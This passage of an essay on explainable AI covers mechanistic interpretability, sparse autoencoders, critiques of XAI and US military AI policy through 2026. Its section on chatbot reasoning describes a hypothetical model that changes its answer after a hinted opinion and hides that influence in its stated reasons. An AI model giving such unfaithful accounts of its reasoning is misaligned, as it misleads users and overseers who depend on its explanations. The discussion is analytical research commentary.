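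Many of the tests were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for, and some relied on two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether an output was explainable, or compared their own explanation with one full of grammatical errors. DARPA's teams had also relied heavily on students and crowd workers, but the programme had planned to compare the same system with and without explanations.

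Suh and colleagues accept that some work needs no user test. For example, when researchers use explanations to discover a scientific principle, experts can check the principle directly. This exception also covers much of the research that developed alongside XAI after 2020, where the users are mostly the researchers themselves.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a trained network's internal calculations. The field grew out of work on visualising image networks, which DARPA's call had also cited, but it became a separate movement. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the name, which first appeared in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to doubt after tests such as scrambling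 a network's weights.

Some of the group moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and in 2021 turned from image models to language models. They compared their task to recovering readable source code from a finished program. One mechanism they described, the induction head, helps a language model continue a pattern. If a text mentions "Colonel Baker" and later reaches the word "Colonel" again, one part of the model finds the earlier "Colonel" and another picks up the word that followed it, which makes "Baker" a likely next word. A saliency map might highlight the earlier name, but it would not show how the model used it.

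Many of the newcomers worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and thought that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Academics who studied language models had been doing similar work since about 2016, and some complained that the newcomers kept reinventing it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same clash and adds that academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe had reported the opposite a year earlier, saying that academics were taking up the label because students and funders liked it.

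They also found four uses of the label. The strictest covers only research that shows which internal steps cause an output. The looser ones cover any study of a model's insides, any work by this community, or interpretability research in general. The field developed through company laboratories, charities concerned with AI risk and academic conferences. DARPA's programme made a minor contribution, for instance by supporting the follow-up to Network Dissection, which had labelled what single units respond to.

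Single units turned out to be a poor place to look for meaning in many networks, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. Anthropic's results with the method in 2023 led many other groups to take it up. In outline, it works like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the numbers that one layer produces for each word.
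2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of numbers from a long list of patterns, called features, using as few as possible at a time.
3. They read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a name.
4. They strengthen or remove the feature inside the model and check whether the output changes as the name would suggest.

In the second step, a common form of training minimises

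Σ(x − x̂)² + λ × Σf

Here x stands for the layer's numbers, x̂ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and f for the strength of each feature. The first part penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has only two units and the autoencoder has learned three features: "bread" is (1, 0), "base" is (0, 1) and "lorry" is (0.6, 0.8). For one word the layer produces (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could rebuild this exactly from 1.2 of "bread" and 1.6 of "base", a total strength of 2.8, or from 2 of "lorry" alone, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. It uses "lorry" because that total is lower. Someone looking at the two units separately would see both active and might conclude that the model was representing bread and a base.

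The method assumes that a layer combines its features by simple addition, which may not hold everywhere. The names also need the fourth step, which takes a lot of resources. Without it, researchers know what a feature responds to but not what it does, the same weakness Network Dissection had.

None of this was designed for DARPA's end users. An engineer can search thousands of features for one that should not be there, and a safety researcher who suspects that a model's answers are misleading has good reason to look at its calculations instead. An analyst with 109 flags to review can do neither, and a list of active features would not tell her which flags were false. To make the results useful to her, researchers would need the interface and the user tests that DARPA asked its teams for.

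### What a chatbot's reasons reveal

Anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons and get a fluent reply, which seems to solve the interface problem. Many chatbots also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Afroogh and colleagues cite research by Miles Turpin and others arguing that these steps often fail to capture how the model reached its answer, so the stated reasons may not be what the field calls "faithful".

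In a hypothetical test, a researcher asks a chatbot a multiple-choice question, and it answers C. She asks again in a new conversation, adding that a professor thinks the answer is B. The chatbot now answers B and gives three sensible arguments for that answer, without mentioning the professor. If this happens consistently, the remark changed the answer and the chatbot left it out of its written reasons. Someone who read only the second conversation could not have noticed the omission.

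The written steps can still affect the final answer, because a language model produces its text one piece at a time and takes in what it has already written. A researcher can test this by changing a number halfway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. The model was using that step if the answer changes to match, and may not have been if the answer stays the same. Reasons that a chatbot gives only when asked afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so they are post hoc, like the sentences that Lisa Anne Hendricks's second network wrote about birds.

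An analyst can also check whether a stated reason is true. If a chatbot's stated reason for flagging a lorry is that it stopped three times beside a base, she can count the stops in the footage. The reason may be true and useful to her even if the software flagged the lorry for something else. But she can't use it to predict how the software will treat the next lorry, and that ability to predict is what DARPA meant by a mental model. People also do not always check. Afroogh and colleagues cite studies of language models in which explanations made users rely more on both right and wrong answers.

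### Calls to replace XAI

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a broad recent critique of the field by Afroogh and colleagues, adopts DARPA's aim of helping end users decide how far to trust a system, but argues that post hoc explanations of complex models can't achieve it. It exempts inherently interpretable models and accepts that explanation tools help developers find faults. It also lists earlier verdicts that XAI is "in trouble", a myth or already "dead". Its more than forty contributors come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft.

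Their central argument is that an accurate explanation of a large network is too complicated for users to follow, while one that users can follow must omit or distort what the network does. They say more research can't fix this because accuracy and simplicity conflict. They also point out that DARPA meant XAI for end users, but developers have benefited most.

They want experts to test and certify systems instead, so that users can rely on the certificate as they rely on other professional judgements. Their example is paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Researchers would still study the insides of models, but for science rather than to reassure users.

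Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had proposed a way around the dilemma in 2017. A person explaining why one thing happened rather than another needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause. Suppose a simulated underwater vehicle turned back because the current was above two knots, and engineers rerun the mission to confirm that it would otherwise have continued. That explanation is short and true, although it describes almost nothing of the network. It would mislead the operator only if he took it as a rule for every mission.

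The evidence against explanations is also more mixed than Afroogh and colleagues suggest. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not protect the clinicians, but showing that they did harm would require a comparison with the same biased AI without explanations. In several of their other examples, people trusted a system less after an explanation. They concede at one point that this may be a success if it teaches users when not to trust the system, and it would count as one under DARPA's original wording.

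Their case is stronger where they rely on the small average benefit of explanations in experiments. Haag's meta-analysis supports them, since it found almost no gain from explanations over showing people the AI's advice alone. But certification would not solve the analyst's problem either, because even if a certificate assured her that one flag in twelve is real, she would still have to find out which one.

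Other critics want to reform the field. Robert Hoffman examined 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021 and found that most gave shallow explanations. The most helpful kind, in which the user and the system adapt to each other, was the least used. Afroogh and colleagues count this against XAI, but it could equally be a reason to build more systems that explain in this way. Oregon State's review procedure, which made users predict and criticise a program's moves, is evidence that a more active approach can work.

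Suh and colleagues also compare AI with medicine but draw a different lesson. They write that no drug company would release a drug without clinical trials, however sure it was of the biology, and that explanations should have to pass the same kind of test. They reject the objection that representative participants are hard to find, since AI researchers accept test data that is just as unrepresentative. On this view, a developer has to show that her explanations help the people they are for, but doesn't have to settle whether explanations work in general.

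European law limits how far anyone could adopt the proposal to replace explanations with certificates. Since the Court of Justice's ruling in February 2025, a person refused a loan by a fully automated system has been entitled to an explanation of the result. A lender could not meet this requirement by showing the applicant that experts had approved the software.

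## Explanation in US military AI policy, 2020 to 2026

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, while DARPA's teams were still building and testing their systems. The principles called for the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in both combat and non-combat uses. Traceability is the closest of the five to explanation, but it mostly concerns what the department's staff know about how engineers built a system.

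### What "traceable" demands

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* states that the department must develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". This includes having "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

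The department could satisfy all of this without anyone knowing why a system made a particular decision. DARPA's analyst might know which lorry journeys the software learned from, who labelled them and how engineers tested the result, and still not know why it flagged the lorry on her screen.

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, which proposed them in October 2019. In the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the people who had to understand the system were "technical experts". The department changed this to "relevant personnel", which can include an operator or a commander. But the board had chosen its methods with specialists in mind:

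- datasheets that record where the training data came from, who collected it and what it is suitable for
- model cards, which are similar summaries for trained models
- automatic probes, which run made-up cases through a system in service to check for bias or odd behaviour
- reviews after a deployment, if the system can store enough data
- logs of who used the system and for what purpose

Probes suit a system that keeps learning. Engineers could run the same hundred invented journeys through the lorry software every week and investigate any changes in its answers. If the software had stopped learning, its answers would stay the same, so engineers would need new cases to discover that smugglers had switched to a different lorry.

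The board also wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the version the department adopted covers only development, deployment and use. Under that version, the analyst who told Gunning that she would take the blame for a bad recommendation is still responsible for how she uses the software. It leaves open who is responsible for a bad result when everybody used the system properly.

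Unlike DARPA's 2016 call, the board's document discusses the people an AI system assesses. It describes a case in which Idaho set disability benefits with an automated formula that it did not show to recipients. A judge ruled in 2016 that this violated due process. The board recommended giving military personnel a way to dispute a system's assessment of them. A sergeant denied promotion by the software would be in much the same position as the refused loan applicant. The five principles do not include this recommendation.

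### Weapons that people can explain

The Department of Defense used the word "explainable" when it revised its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to choose appropriate technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre linked this new clause to the spread of deep learning after 2012 and to the 2020 principles.

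The directive's phrase "explainable by" means that staff must be able to explain the machine, whereas DARPA used "explainable" to mean a machine that explained itself to its user. An engineer who could describe a missile's software to a commander or an investigator might satisfy the directive. The requirement is also flexible, because designers decide what is "appropriate" by considering how much harm an unintended attack could do.

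The policy requires less explanation for operators. Their display must make clear which actions they have to take and which the system will take. But as in the 2012 version, the display does not have to show why the software has classed an object as a missile.

For confidence in a weapon, the directive relies on training, doctrine, tactics and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, with new tests after any change. Senior officials generally have to review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the revision clarified the policy more than it changed it. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted transparent reviews and rare waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

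The directive does little for either of the users in DARPA's call because it still excludes unarmed vehicles and software that only sorts intelligence. The 2020 principles cover both kinds of system but require only the looser kind of understanding.

### The 2026 strategy

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, set out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force, with speed as the priority (Department of War, 2026). It told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", and wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release.

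The memorandum's public text does not mention the 2020 principles or call for explanations. It uses the word "interpretable" once, when it says a deterrence project should produce "interpretable results". This seems to refer to the effects of military pressure rather than to a model's reasoning. A section on "Responsible AI" requires models to be free from ideological tuning and from suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The memorandum also orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, which leaves the standing of the 2020 principles unclear. It has classified annexes, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

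The strategy tracks how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Usage is a poor measure of what DARPA called appropriate trust. An analyst who accepts every flag the software raises uses it at least as much as one who checks each flag and rejects the bad ones.

The memorandum also lists testing among the areas where "blockers" slow the department down. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law. This could weaken the part of the 2023 directive that was meant to give people confidence in a weapon, although it doesn't abolish testing.

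CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned the department against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The whole directive was open to revision, including its clause on explanation.

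Congress was meanwhile considering a rule about individual decisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The Defense Science Board had asked for a record of machines' reasoning ten years earlier. The bill would also require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and a central record of failures and near misses.

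Such a record would be useful to an investigator, but it is not obvious what the "logic" of a neural network is. If the weapon stored its input image, the model version and the output, engineers could rerun the decision and change one fact at a time, as Lewis Johnson's Debrief did with simulated pilots. They might learn that the software had mistaken a water tank for a fuel tank. The operator would learn this only after the strike, unless the system also had a display that showed the reason beforehand.

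NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, although it would require the department to share details of its safety testing with Congress. LawAI, which analyses AI law, lists a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the previous year's defence act.

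The 2020 principles treated explanation as a matter of general understanding, the 2023 directive made it a qualified requirement for weapons, and the public strategy of 2026 did not mention it.

### Deciding as trusted people do

By 2021, DARPA had moved on from explaining decisions. In his slides summarising the XAI programme, Turek divided the audience for explanations into developers, end users (including service members) and policymakers. End users needed explanations to help them make decisions and to "justify actions taken". The second purpose introduced accountability, which the 2016 call had left out. Policymakers and regulators needed to see that decisions were defensible and followed the rules. In the second half of the presentation, Turek turned to how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer.

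His examples of difficult decisions included ones with too little time, conflicting advice, or only bad options. A medic with several casualties and one place on a helicopter may face all three. She can learn from an explanation why a machine chose one casualty, but if experienced medics disagree about whom to send, she has no correct answer to check it against.

Turek borrowed an idea from medical imaging. When several radiologists outline the same brain tumour, their outlines differ, so researchers can compare the software's outline with the whole range of theirs instead of a single correct one. For decisions, testers would give the same scenarios to a group of trusted people and to the machine, describe how each tends to decide, and calculate how closely the machine matches the group. The slides show one machine with an alignment of 0.83 and another with 0.1, but don't include a formula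 for it.

An invented example shows how such a score could work. Ten trusted medics each choose one of three casualties for the helicopter, and testers run two AI systems many times on the same scenario:

| Casualty chosen | Medics | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst wound | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Best chance of survival | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Quickest to load | 10% | 10% | 80% |

One simple score is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each row. System A gets 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, and System B gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. A commander would have reason to prefer System A without knowing how either one works.

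A system that always chose the worst wound would score only 0.6, although most of the medics would agree with it every time. A system that chose at random in the same proportions as the medics would score a perfect 1 without considering the casualties at all. Testers would need to use many varied scenarios and check that the system's choices changed for the same reasons as the medics' choices. Even then, a system that closely matched the trusted people would reproduce any mistakes they shared.

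In 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme based on this idea, with battlefield triage as its test case. Testers measure a machine's tendencies in advance, and people use those measurements instead of explanations when deciding whether to delegate to it. In the XAI programme, a vehicle operator was supposed to study the machine's reasons until he could predict what it would do. An operator may still want a reason when the machine makes a choice that surprises him.

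### Guarantees and interpretability

Assured Autonomy, a separate DARPA programme, had already tried to prove that vehicles that learn would stay within safe limits. In 2024 DARPA announced AI Quantified, a programme to find mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when. With such a guarantee, a commander would know how far to rely on a system under stated conditions, but not why it made a particular recommendation, so guarantees supplement explanations more than they replace them.

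The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to return to studying how AI models work internally. It said that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes such models hard to use in defence. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards.

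This was close to Gunning's 2016 complaint, but the remedy differed because interpretability research mostly serves specialists, not the people who use a model in the field. The department's January 2026 strategy cites the Action Plan twice but mentions neither DARPA nor this assignment. An order to deploy new models within 30 days also leaves specialists little time to examine them.

### Where the XAI tools went

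The reuse Turek reported in July 2021 was in research. Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding sabotaged models became part of a collaboration with TrojAI, a project of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on explaining diagnoses of collapsed lungs. Both are sensible uses of the methods, and the TrojAI work could protect military models, but neither gave explanations to intelligence analysts or drone operators.

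The Pentagon's office for operational testing included XAI in its list of projects in May 2022, which shows that weapons testers were interested in it. A year after the programme had ended, the U.S. Department of Defense page still described what it "aims to create" and called autonomous machines "on the horizon". The page mentions no system that used the results. If an intelligence agency has adopted one of the tools for classified work, the public would probably not know.

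### The AI that forces adopted

The military adopted other AI on a much larger scale. GenAI.mil, one of the seven lead projects in the 2026 strategy, is meant to give commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

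*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the department had also approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that made more use of AI in choosing targets possible. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described software agents built for speed and noted continuing concern about how to govern them. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting might move faster than people could check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

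If a hypothetical tool proposed ten targets in a minute and an officer needed six minutes to check each one, she would need an hour to check that minute's output. A short explanation that pointed her to the right piece of footage could cut that time, but it could also persuade her to skip the footage. DARPA's teams never faced this time pressure because the agency had told them that it would not score processing time.

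The 2023 directive may not cover such tools, because software that recommends a target to an officer is not obviously a weapon. CSIS argued that treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system would mean updating the definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argued for updating the definitions. In June, a senator asked how the revised directive would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations (Vincent, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

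An officer can ask a language model to explain a recommendation, which earlier targeting software may not have allowed. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached the recommendation, but the officer can check any evidence it cites, such as a report of tanks in a village.

In early 2026, the department and Anthropic publicly disputed how the department could use the company's models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Better explanations of the models' reasoning would not have resolved this dispute.

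### Explanation or testing

The legal argument for explanation starts from the duties of the person who approves an attack. The 2023 directive requires her to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, under which she has to judge whether a particular building is a military target and how many civilians the attack may harm. The software's accuracy on other buildings cannot settle those questions. She needs evidence about this building, and an explanation is useful if it helps her find some. On this argument, the explanation has to be specific enough to check, even if it reveals little about the model.

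Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that AI should be treated like other military technology. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and the Navy's manual tells the pilot to "remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch. Grabbing the stick would make a crash more likely. Pilots trust the computer because it works, and they remain responsible for the aircraft.

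Kahn thinks the main danger is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Having a person oversee the system does not prevent this. She thinks armed forces are better placed than companies to control it, because they can decide how their people train, what doctrine they follow and which systems pass their tests. The experiments on over-reliance give her some support, since explanations often made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

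However, choosing targets is not much like a catapult launch, which happens in nearly the same way every time and which everybody can see succeed or fail. Enemies change their behaviour to defeat the software, and nobody may ever learn whether the software correctly identified a building that a missile destroyed.

CSIS's *Help Wanted*, by Carol Kuntz, gives an example of how a good test record can mislead. An algorithm trained on data about Russian tanks identifies enemy tanks very accurately. Then the United States fights alongside a country that also uses Russian tanks, and the same algorithm labels allied tanks as enemy tanks. A saliency map would not help, because it would correctly highlight the turret and make the identification look more convincing.

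Kuntz proposes teaching soldiers the key assumptions behind an algorithm and having them practise spotting operations that break those assumptions. This explains the whole model rather than one decision, and the explanation comes from people in advance, not from a machine at the time. Because it is also a form of training, the two sides of the argument are closer than they seem. She opposes any use of generative AI for final targeting and firing decisions because it makes random errors.

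In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College accepts that tested reliability is a good basis for trust in software that identifies vehicles, since people can check its answers and retrain it. He thinks it is a poor basis for trust in language models that write plans or predict what an enemy intends. A plan that failed may still have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a coincidence in the data, so counting successes proves little. He also cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Pfaff wants systems that present information intelligibly, show their uncertainty and let staff revise their view as events unfold.

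Testing also takes a lot of trials. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly

3 / n

If a system completes 300 trials without failing, it probably fails less than once in a hundred uses. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure, or a thousand a day for a month. They can run that many in a simulator, but not with real vehicles at sea. The result also applies only to the version they tested, in conditions like those of the test.

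A track record has the same limit, and a military that replaces its models within 30 days of each new release has to keep building a new one. The committee's bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds. People who believe testing can replace explanation have as much reason to object to that cut as people who want explanations.
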